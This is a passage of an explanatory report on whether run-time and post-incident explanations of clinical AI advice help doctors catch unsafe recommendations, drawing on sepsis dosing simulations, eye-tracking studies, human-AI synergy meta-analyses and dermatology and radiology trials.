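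Experience with a system can also lead doctors to trust it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A doctor may see only ten correct suggestions from a new system before its first error. The effect could be worse with a more accurate system, since highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias.

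Even a doctor who has learned from a past incident may not correct an AI system's advice if doing so takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort.

Run-time explanations can also contribute to learning. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which post-hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. A doctor who reads the AI's explanations every day may learn how it tends to behave, and she would still have that knowledge when the explanations fail to load.

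### Decisions that repeat every hour

In intensive care, an explanation that comes too late for one decision can still inform later ones. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour only. At that rate, a patient who stays three days might need 72 such decisions. If the first dose, given at noon, is harmful, a quick review can be ready for the one o'clock dose. A review that takes a full day comes too late for the first 24 decisions but is in time for the other 48.

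So an explanation given after an incident can still affect the patient's treatment. It comes too late to change the noon dose, but it may affect most of the doses that follow. How much this helps depends on whether the harm is reversible. A doctor can turn down a vasopressor within minutes, though the extra strain may already have harmed the heart. A surgeon who has removed an organ cannot adjust the treatment an hour later, so an explanation given after the operation can help only other patients.

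A 50-minute investigation will have less evidence than one that lasts a month, so the team may act on a wrong explanation of the fault. A quick investigation still makes sense at the bedside, because the doctor has to choose the next dose even if no one fully understands the last one.

### Changes to the software

Audits can also lead people to retrain the model, change the threshold for an alert or train staff differently. In the worked example, correcting the adviser helped more in the second 100 cases than the run-time explanations did, and the doctor did not have to read anything. She still accepted every suggestion, but more of them were good.

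Perhaps the most important objection to treating run-time explanations as the only ones that matter is that an explanation given after an incident can lead to a correction, which can reach every later patient whose doctor uses the software. A run-time explanation has to work for each decision, on a doctor who may be tired or in a hurry. But the correction has to be a good one. If a hospital responds to a run of false sepsis alarms by raising the alert threshold, the software will interrupt staff less often but will also miss more cases of sepsis.

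The original argument holds despite these objections if "the decision" means a single decision about a single suggestion, because an explanation that comes afterwards cannot change it. But the argument fails for later decisions, which post-incident explanations can influence through doctors' knowledge, their expectations and the software itself. A hospital choosing whether to pay for run-time explanations or audits therefore cannot decide only on the grounds that audits come too late for the first patient.

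### Whether a well-tested algorithm needs explaining

Some writers think good decisions may require neither kind of explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explainability in medical AI, and Blackman and Veerapen treat him as a figurehead for that view. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without a clear account of how it stabilises mood, because they had evidence that it worked. London also points out that plausible explanations have misled medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, believing that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

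McCradden and Stedman make a similar comparison with drugs. To prescribe a drug responsibly, a clinician needs to know that it works, and in which patients and under what conditions researchers tested it, but not how it works. They conclude that explanations of individual predictions are not sufficient for good clinical decisions and may not be necessary. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms, most clinicians said they did not necessarily need to know how an algorithm reached its decision if high accuracy was guaranteed. Some noted that an emergency leaves no time to reason about a computer's output.

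The formula gives this view some support. When 90 of 100 suggestions are right, a perfect explanation, one that made the doctor reject every bad suggestion and no good ones, would help her get only 7 more cases right. When 98 are right, it would help her get only 1.4 more right. An imperfect explanation would also have less room for error at this higher accuracy. If it made her reject 60% of the bad suggestions, it would do more harm than good once she rejected more than about 3% of the good ones.

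Relying on an accurate aid can improve people's decisions overall and still lead them into avoidable errors, as an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows. Students monitored a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that gave correct directives 94% of the time. Those with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But on the six occasions when the aid told them to do the wrong thing, they obeyed it 3.92 times on average. They could have avoided these errors without an explanation of the aid, because the gauges and map in front of them contradicted each wrong directive, and Skitka had told them that those instruments were always accurate.

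Several replies to London concern what accuracy tests miss. One is that results may not carry over to a new hospital. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model that outperformed eye specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease during development, but could not grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. They answer that developers can disclose how they trained and tested a model, so that a clinician can check whether her patient resembles the people in the data. This is a fair answer for recorded differences, such as age, but it helps less with a rare combination of conditions, such as a leaking valve and raised blood pressure.

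Accuracy figures are also averages, so they can hide poor performance on some kinds of case, such as the complex cases in the sepsis evaluation by Sivaraman and colleagues. A doctor who knew only the overall result would have had good reason to trust the system on those cases too. More detailed testing could have warned her about complex cases as a group, without any explanation of individual suggestions, but she would still have had to work out which suggestions in that group were bad.

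Another worry is that a doctor who disagrees with an unexplained suggestion cannot rationally resolve the conflict. McCradden and Stedman reply that she can base her decision on the patient's circumstances. In their example, an algorithm gives two patients the same prediction of readiness to go home. One lives near the hospital and could easily return. The other lives in a rural area, is underinsured and tends not to seek care, so a wrong prediction would be more dangerous. The doctor can reasonably treat them differently without knowing how the algorithm works. Likewise, the high blood pressure and leaking valve are reason enough to reject the vasopressor dose. An explanation would matter more if the patient's condition didn't settle the question and the screen showed, for instance, that the adviser had relied on an old blood pressure reading.

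Blackman and Veerapen offer a mathematical argument supporting London. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all possible algorithms, so the best explainable algorithm can at most equal the best algorithm overall, and requiring explainability can never improve performance. This is correct for choosing between models, but it isn't an objection to post-hoc methods, which leave the model unchanged. In the worked example, the adviser made 90 good suggestions with or without the explanations, and any loss came from the doctor rejecting good suggestions.

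Some people want explanations for reasons other than accuracy. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that hospitals owe patients explanations when they use AI to allocate medical resources, because a fair procedure requires more than an accurate result. A patient who loses an intensive care bed to someone else may want to know why, even if the algorithm is nearly always right. *Who moved my scan?* suggests that clinicians who now prefer accuracy could demand more explanation as the rules on liability develop.

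London's argument is weaker against post-incident explanations. A trial can show that an adviser is right 98% of the time, but to eliminate the remaining errors, a hospital has to find out what caused them. If most involve a mistyped body weight, the hospital can fix the form where nurses enter the weight and leave the algorithm alone.

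## Whether explanations help intensive care doctors reject unsafe advice

A research group at Imperial College London examined whether explanations help doctors catch dangerous recommendations, in three linked studies of how intensive care doctors treat sepsis. The doctors were fairly good at rejecting extreme doses, but the researchers found no clear sign that the explanations helped.

### From an unsafe recommendation to a rejection

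In their eye-tracking paper, Nagendran and colleagues break the idea down into four steps:

1. The software gives the doctor an unsafe recommendation.
2. It also gives her an explanation for the recommendation.
3. She notices something wrong with the explanation, or finds nothing in it that would justify such an unusual recommendation.
4. She rejects the recommendation.

Suppose the dosing adviser recommends a steep vasopressor increase for the patient with the leaking heart valve, and the screen lists high lactate and low urine output as the main reasons. The doctor sees that neither the valve nor the raised blood pressure is on the list, concludes that the adviser did not account for them, and leaves the dose unchanged.

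This can go wrong in several ways. She may not read the explanation. She may read it and see nothing odd, because lactate and urine output are sensible things to consider in sepsis whether or not the recommended dose is safe. Or she may notice that it doesn't mention the valve and follow the advice anyway, because she assumes the software has found a pattern in thousands of patients that no doctor could see.

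An explanation can also make a doctor's decision worse. In an interview for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink". Rethinking is a good habit when the software is right, but it could lead a doctor to abandon a safe dose when the software is wrong.

And since she might reject an obviously wrong dose without any explanation, a high rejection rate is not enough to show that explanations work.

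Some evidence suggests that people can see a poor explanation and still follow the advice, but it is weaker than it first appears. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) asked 167 people online to predict the school grades of Portuguese students, then let them revise each prediction after seeing one from a neural network. Some participants worked with a good network and others with a deliberately worse one. Some saw a LIME explanation of their network's prediction, some saw an explanation of the other network's prediction, and some saw none.

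Nagendran and colleagues cite this experiment as a sign that people may follow advice merely because it comes with an explanation, and Shafti and colleagues interpret their results for the good network that way. But their detailed results don't fit this interpretation well. Participants with the good network changed their predictions more when they saw no explanation than when they saw a matching one. Participants with the poor network changed their predictions less when the explanation was mismatched than when it matched or was absent. So people working with the poor network seem to have discounted advice that came with a mismatched explanation, which is what a safety check requires.

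Clinical evidence is less encouraging. In a test of software that recommends psychiatric drugs, which Nagendran and colleagues also cite, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations.

### Weight of advice

To find out how much a recommendation influenced a doctor, researchers can ask her for a dose before she sees it and again afterwards. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from her first dose to the recommended dose that she then covers:

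**Weight of advice = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)**

For example, a doctor plans to give 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, per kilogram of body weight per minute. The adviser recommends 0.50, and she settles on 0.20. The weight of advice is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way to the recommended dose. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If she moves away from the advice, the weight is negative.

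The measure captures partial changes that a count of accepted and rejected recommendations would miss. This is useful because doctors often compromise, and Sivaraman and colleagues found that some adapted poor sepsis advice into better plans. But the measure is undefined when the doctor's first dose matches the advice, because the denominator is zero. If the two doses are nearly the same, even a trivial adjustment can produce a very large number.

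The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the change was safe. If the adviser had recommended 0.14 instead of 0.50, the same weight of 0.25 would have raised the dose by only 0.01 instead of 0.10. A doctor who treats every recommendation with the same moderate scepticism still changes the dose most when the advice is most extreme.

### Doses with and without an explanation

Of the three studies, only the earliest, from 2023, compared advice that came with an explanation to the same kind of advice without one. In it, Nagendran and colleagues gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 patient cases each on a computer, the first four for practice. For each case, the doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour.

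The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a real reinforcement learning system whose developers had trained it on the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through cases in four versions:

- **Baseline:** the patient's data alone.
- **Peers:** the data and the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients.
- **AI:** the data and the AI Clinician's recommended doses.
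- **AI with explanation:** the data, the recommended doses and a list of the five inputs that mattered most.

Different doctors saw different versions of the same patient's case. The researchers did not ask for a dose before showing the advice, so they could not calculate a weight of advice. Instead, they measured how far each patient's doses differed from those in the baseline version.

| Information added to the patient's data | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in noradrenaline (micrograms per kg per minute) |
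|---|---|---|
| Peers' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed the doctors' prescriptions significantly, but adding an explanation made almost no further difference. The doctors took an average of 79 seconds per case with the recommendation alone and 83 seconds with the explanation as well, a difference that was not statistically significant.

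These averages could still hide a benefit. If the explanations made doctors follow good recommendations more closely and bad ones less closely, the two effects might cancel out. The researchers could not check this by counting right and wrong doses, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients. So the experiment tested whether a simple explanation makes advice more influential, but not whether it helps doctors tell safe advice from unsafe advice.

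The explanation was also poorly suited to warning doctors about unsafe doses. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The researchers ranked a patient's measurements by how close they were to the group's average, and showed doctors the top five. These measurements showed why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why the dose suited the group. Because the ranking favoured measurements on which the patient was typical of the group, the list was least likely to include whatever made the patient unusual and might have made the recommended dose unsafe.

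Several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues suggest other reasons for the small effect. The recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone open to persuasion, or doctors tired from repeated dosing decisions may have got into the habit of always using or always ignoring the explanation.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

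The leaking valve case comes from the simulation that Festor and colleagues published in 2025. They invented the AI's advice so that most specialists would agree on which doses were dangerous. Each of 38 intensive care doctors assessed six simulated patients, with a monitor, a paper chart and a member of the research team acting as the nurse. Two of the six recommendations each doctor saw were unsafe, for a total of 76 in 228 trials.

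The doctor first examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline. A large screen then showed the AI's recommendation with four explanations:

- a description in words of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- the predicted effect of the dose on short-term mortality
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had most influenced the recommendation

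The doctor could then change her doses. Finally, the researchers asked whether she would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically. They asked this separately because a doctor may disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract compares the 29% with a figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations, but the 92% includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. The 83% is the fairer comparison because, like the 29%, it counts only recommendations that doctors stopped outright.

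Asking for help was still a sensible reaction. Festor and colleagues think a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the unsafe dose, although one may not be free to come in a busy unit at night. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before they saw the AI's advice and in 57% after unsafe advice. The fall to 36% after safe advice was not statistically significant.

Even with four explanations on the screen, the doctors failed to stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. They also stopped about 44 of the 152 safe ones. In real care, doctors could lose good advice this way, although a doctor who stops a safe dose may well replace it with another safe one.

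Weight of advice is only a proportion of the gap between the planned and recommended doses, so the same weight changes a prescription more when the gap is larger. Doctors did not give unsafe recommendations significantly less weight than safe ones, but the unsafe vasopressor doses were further from what they had planned. The average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses showed the opposite pattern, shifting by 40 ml per hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. Doctors who say they would stop a dangerous recommendation may therefore still be influenced by it.

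People in the room could also sway the decision. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop an unsafe dose then agreed to allow it. A clear explanation on a screen might not help a junior doctor much when a colleague is telling her to trust the AI.

### Where the doctors looked

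If explanations helped doctors catch unsafe advice, one might expect doctors to study them more closely when the advice looked wrong. To test this, the researchers had fitted the 38 doctors with eye-tracking glasses, which worked properly for 19 of them. Nagendran and colleagues reported the results in 2024. They counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Festor and colleagues report that nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself, and that the explanations did not clearly attract more attention. Doctors also did not look significantly more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice, so there was little outward sign that they were trying to work out what had gone wrong.

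The doctors may not have needed the explanations to recognise unsafe advice. Each had just assessed the patient and settled on a dose, so a recommendation several times higher would have stood out at once. This would explain why they paid attention to the recommended dose but not to the reasons given for it.

But with only 19 doctors, the study could not settle whether doctors paid more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. The average number of fixations on the explanations was 94 in unsafe cases, a quarter more than the 75 in safe ones. The confidence intervals overlapped (77 to 111 and 59 to 90), and the researchers calculated afterwards that the sample was too small to detect a difference reliably.

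Gaze is an imperfect guide to thought. A doctor can get what she needs from a bar chart at a glance, or stare at a paragraph without taking it in. Even if doctors had looked at the explanations much longer when the advice was unsafe, researchers would still have to show that this was why the doctors rejected it.

### Usefulness ratings and behaviour

The Imperial studies give good reason to distrust users' ratings of how useful explanations are, which developers often use to evaluate them. In the 2023 experiment, doctors rated the explanations' usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average rating of 2.22, and senior doctors gave 1.97. These ratings did not predict how closely a doctor's prescriptions followed the AI's recommendations when they came with explanations.

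The doctors in the eye-tracking study were more positive, with an average rating of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But their ratings of the four explanations did not match how much they looked at each one. They rated the influential past cases lowest, at 1.4, although they looked at them about six times as much as expected from their size on the screen. They looked at the list of important inputs about three times as much as expected. The past cases had more text, so doctors may have spent longer on them because they were harder to read.

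A hospital that chose between explanations by questionnaire could therefore pick one that doctors like but that has no effect on what they prescribe, or discard one that works. The senior doctor who said a plausible explanation would make them rethink may be right, but the only way to know is to observe that doctor making decisions.

Doctors' ratings of explanations matter to a hospital because doctors who dislike an explanation may refuse to use the software at all. But the ratings do not measure whether the explanation makes their prescriptions safer.

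### How fair a test the simulation was

The simulation's biggest limitation is that every doctor saw explanations in every case. Without them, doctors might have stopped the same 83% of unsafe recommendations, or 70%, which would mean the explanations helped a great deal, or 90%, which would mean they did harm. The doses that doctors chose before seeing the AI screen only allow a comparison with no advice at all, not with advice given without an explanation. The worked example in the previous section depended on how many good and bad suggestions a doctor rejects *because of* an explanation, and the simulation can't provide either number.

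The explanations were also identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case. A doctor shown a dangerous vasopressor dose for the patient with the leaking valve would have seen the same important inputs and past cases as a doctor shown a reasonable one. She might still have noticed that the reasons did not fit the dose. An explanation that exposed the fault, for instance by showing that the adviser had no information about the valve, might have worked better.

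Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a design with six groups. Three would receive safe advice and three unsafe advice. In each set of three, one group would see a good explanation, one a poor explanation and one none. In their own study, they also showed all four explanations at once, so nobody can tell whether one helped while another hindered.

The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe labels. Doctors would probably miss less obvious errors more often. In a diagnostic study that Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Explanations could also help most with subtle errors, since a doctor doesn't need one to reject a plainly absurd dose.

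Doctors in an experiment may also be unusually watchful. A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Researchers need enough errors to study, but not so many that participants stop trusting the software. To balance the two, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment with 35 clinicians on time-critical emergencies, made three of every twelve recommendations wrong. In a hospital, a long run of sound advice may increase automation bias. Doctors there may also be short of time, while those in the simulation were under no time pressure.

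On-screen explanations do not guarantee that doctors will stop even extreme errors, since 17% of these errors got through. A basic list of important inputs is also unlikely to change the average influence of dosing advice much. A regulator should not accept a high usefulness rating as proof that an explanation protects patients. But the three studies cannot show that explanations are useless against unsafe advice, because none compared how often doctors rejected it with and without an explanation.

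### Later experiments on treatment and advice

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) reports an experiment that tested advice on insulin doses with and without explanations. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first without AI, then with the AI's dose, and then with the dose and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. The reference answer for each case was a dose that three specialists had agreed on.

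| Information available to the clinician | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's data only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose with explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The full system, which gave both a dose and an explanation, significantly reduced errors compared with no AI. But the further improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Practice may explain part of this further improvement, since the clinicians always saw the explanations last, on cases they had already worked through twice. The overall improvement came mainly from the four junior clinicians. The senior clinicians' accuracy changed little, although confidence rose in both groups.

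The researchers then replaced the explanations for ten cases with false ones, made by shuffling which inputs had supposedly raised or lowered the dose, without telling the clinicians. The system's benefit shrank and in some instances reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This design is almost the opposite of the Imperial simulation, in which the explanations stayed the same and the doses became dangerous. The result suggests that clinicians take in what an explanation contains, because they would otherwise have done equally well with a false one.

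How clinicians use the explanations is less clear. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so a clinician who spotted a nonsensical explanation and became less sure of the dose would have scored lower, even though doubt was reasonable. The experiment shows that a bad explanation can reduce the benefit of decent advice, but because the advised doses were the system's ordinary ones, it doesn't show that a good explanation can help a doctor reject dangerous advice.

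Evidence from language models suggests that making advice more convincing can lead doctors to accept it when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model's help raised 46 physicians' accuracy on a set of questions from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the model's answer 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one.

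A citation gives the physician a reason to believe an answer, much as an explanation does, although it doesn't describe how the model produced the answer. Physicians were more willing to accept answers with citations, whether or not the answers were right. A safety check should instead make them less willing to accept wrong answers. The citations may not explain the whole difference, because the answers that had them may also have differed in other ways.

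A hospital could also have the software withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions made their treatment decisions less accurate than when they worked alone. Withholding those predictions reduced the harm overall, but it made clinicians more likely to undertreat patients. This increase appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice before. Some of these clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong with the patient.

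## Whether doctors and algorithms do better together, and what explanations add

The treatment experiments tested how AI advice and explanations changed doctors' decisions. A hospital could also, in principle, let the software decide alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, where a person and an AI system together perform better than the person alone, from synergy, where they perform better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

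If H, A and T are the accuracy of the human, the AI and the team:

**Augmentation = T − H**

**Synergy = T − (H or A, whichever is higher)**

A team can easily have the first without the second. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which people did several tasks with the same kind of AI advice:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
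| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The people looking for fake reviews did much better with the AI's help, but they would have done even better if they had accepted all of its answers.

Augmentation is the more practical measure where the law or safety requires a doctor to make the final decision. But anyone who argues that a doctor's review makes accurate software more accurate is claiming synergy.

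### What synergy requires

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each diagnose the same 100 invented scans:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 65 | 10 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 20 | 5 |

The doctor alone gets 75 right and the AI alone gets 85. If the team always uses one of their two answers, it can get at most 95, because both are wrong on the other five. Synergy can come only from the 10 scans that the doctor gets right and the AI gets wrong. If she also made all of the AI's mistakes, there would be no such scans, and the team could not beat the AI.

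She also has to know whose answer to use when she and the AI disagree. Let *r* be the share of the 20 scans on which she accepts the AI's right answer, and *k* the share of the 10 on which she keeps her own right answer.

**Team's correct answers = 65 + 20r + 10k**

If she settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, the team gets about 80 right, which is augmentation without synergy. To beat the AI, she has to keep more of her own right answers than she rejects of the AI's, so 10*k* must be greater than 20(1 − *r*). If she accepts 90% of the AI's right answers, she has to keep just over 20% of her own, but that rises to more than 60% if she accepts 70%.

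A merely persuasive explanation would raise *r* and lower *k*. If it moved *r* from 70% to 90% and *k* from 60% to 30%, the team's score would rise from 85 to 86, and a trial that reported only overall accuracy would show a small improvement. But the doctor would be giving up three more of her own right answers, which is automation bias.

### The meta-analyses

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If it were 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 would be a difference of 5 points.

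On average, teams did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human and the AI (*g* = −0.23). When the human was the stronger partner, teams did better than the human alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, they did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another reason may be that a stronger AI usually leaves fewer cases that only the human gets right.

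Explanations made no significant difference to either measure, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give them less attention. This suggestion goes further than the evidence, because the analysis compared experiments that had explanations with other experiments that did not, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and software. The analysis also combined different kinds of explanation, so benefits in some experiments could have cancelled out harm in others.

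Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, dispute the pessimistic conclusion. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but not this feedback, synergy was clearly negative (−0.31). When they had both, it was 0.30, although the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Only 24 results came from conditions with both, and none of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap.

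The idea is plausible, because someone who never finds out which suggestions were wrong has little chance to learn what a bad explanation looks like. Doctors often get slow or ambiguous feedback. A radiologist may hear a biopsy result weeks after reading the scan, and an intensive care doctor never finds out how the patient would have done on a different dose. Reviews of past errors could supply some of the missing feedback, so post-incident explanations might make later run-time ones more useful, though these experiments did not test that.

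Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since built a self-updating meta-analysis in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Augmentation was 0.53. Synergy was −0.35, based on the 171 results for which researchers had also tested the AI alone.

This time, Vaccaro and colleagues report that explanations were associated with greater augmentation, but they report no such link with synergy. This pattern would arise if explanations mainly lead people to accept more of a strong AI's answers, because the team's accuracy would then approach the AI's without exceeding it. The link with augmentation is tentative because the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the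 automated process.

Most of this evidence comes from outside medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models, and pooled diagnostic accuracy results from two of them. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians working with a model did not always do better than the AI.

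In a *JAMA* essay described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work is likely to make the results worse. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. One co-author runs a medical AI company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

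The negative synergy figures support them where AI is the stronger partner, but average accuracy usually counts all mistakes equally. A doctor who overrules the software too often may still prevent its most dangerous errors. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, stopping most of the unsafe doses was worth stopping some safe ones only if the unsafe doses would have done enough harm.

### Language-model explanations of skin conditions

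*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that directly compared several kinds of explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in August 2026. In one part, 153 primary care doctors each diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs, with and without AI. Some doctors saw only an image model's suggested diagnosis and confidence level. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. The researchers selected the photographs so that the image model would be right about 79% of the time.

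Without AI, the doctors' first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a language-model explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. With only about 38 doctors per kind of explanation, the trial cannot show that the explanations did harm, but it makes a large benefit to accuracy unlikely.

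The doctors did much better with AI than without it (augmentation), but no better than the AI alone (no synergy). Across all kinds of explanation, the doctors' first answer with AI was right about 33% of the time, and one of their top three was right about 60% of the time. So in roughly a fifth of cases, the image model was right and the doctor left its answer out of the top three.

The AI's wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors resist the AI's errors, but the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. Each doctor also saw only two or three wrong predictions.

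The language-model explanations did help doctors judge whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 for doctors who saw them, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague, so this could help patients even if her own first answers are no better.

### When the AI is wrong, and who is using it

In the other part of the trial, 623 members of the public judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The image model was right on 10 of each person's 12 photographs. The table shows how much AI changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

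| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. They improved overall accuracy only because the AI was usually right. An explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, explanations would lower overall accuracy for any model that was right less than about 58% of the time.

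Xu and colleagues describe how this can happen. When the image model mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, the language model gave reasons supporting that diagnosis, such as a difference in shape between the mole's two halves. These are real warning signs of melanoma, but they were ambiguous in the photograph, and people without medical training had little basis for doubting the explanation.

The public and the doctors had different tasks, so Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, which suggests that expertise offers some protection.

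Part of the evidence for this is a count of "deferential" participants, those who were right only when the AI was right. This measure mixes deference with lack of skill. A doctor who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three-in-four chance of misjudging all of the two or three photographs that the AI got wrong, and would then count as deferential.

Experience may protect doctors less if they see the AI's answer first. Among doctors who saw language-model explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came before their own diagnosis than when it came after.

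### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported a more positive result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case included a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without a language model. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

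| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy (points) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

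Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its short answer, a statistically significant difference. But GPT-4 also got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, so better advice could account for up to 5 of those points. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer statistically significant when they included only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also excluded the cases where the format most affected the advice.

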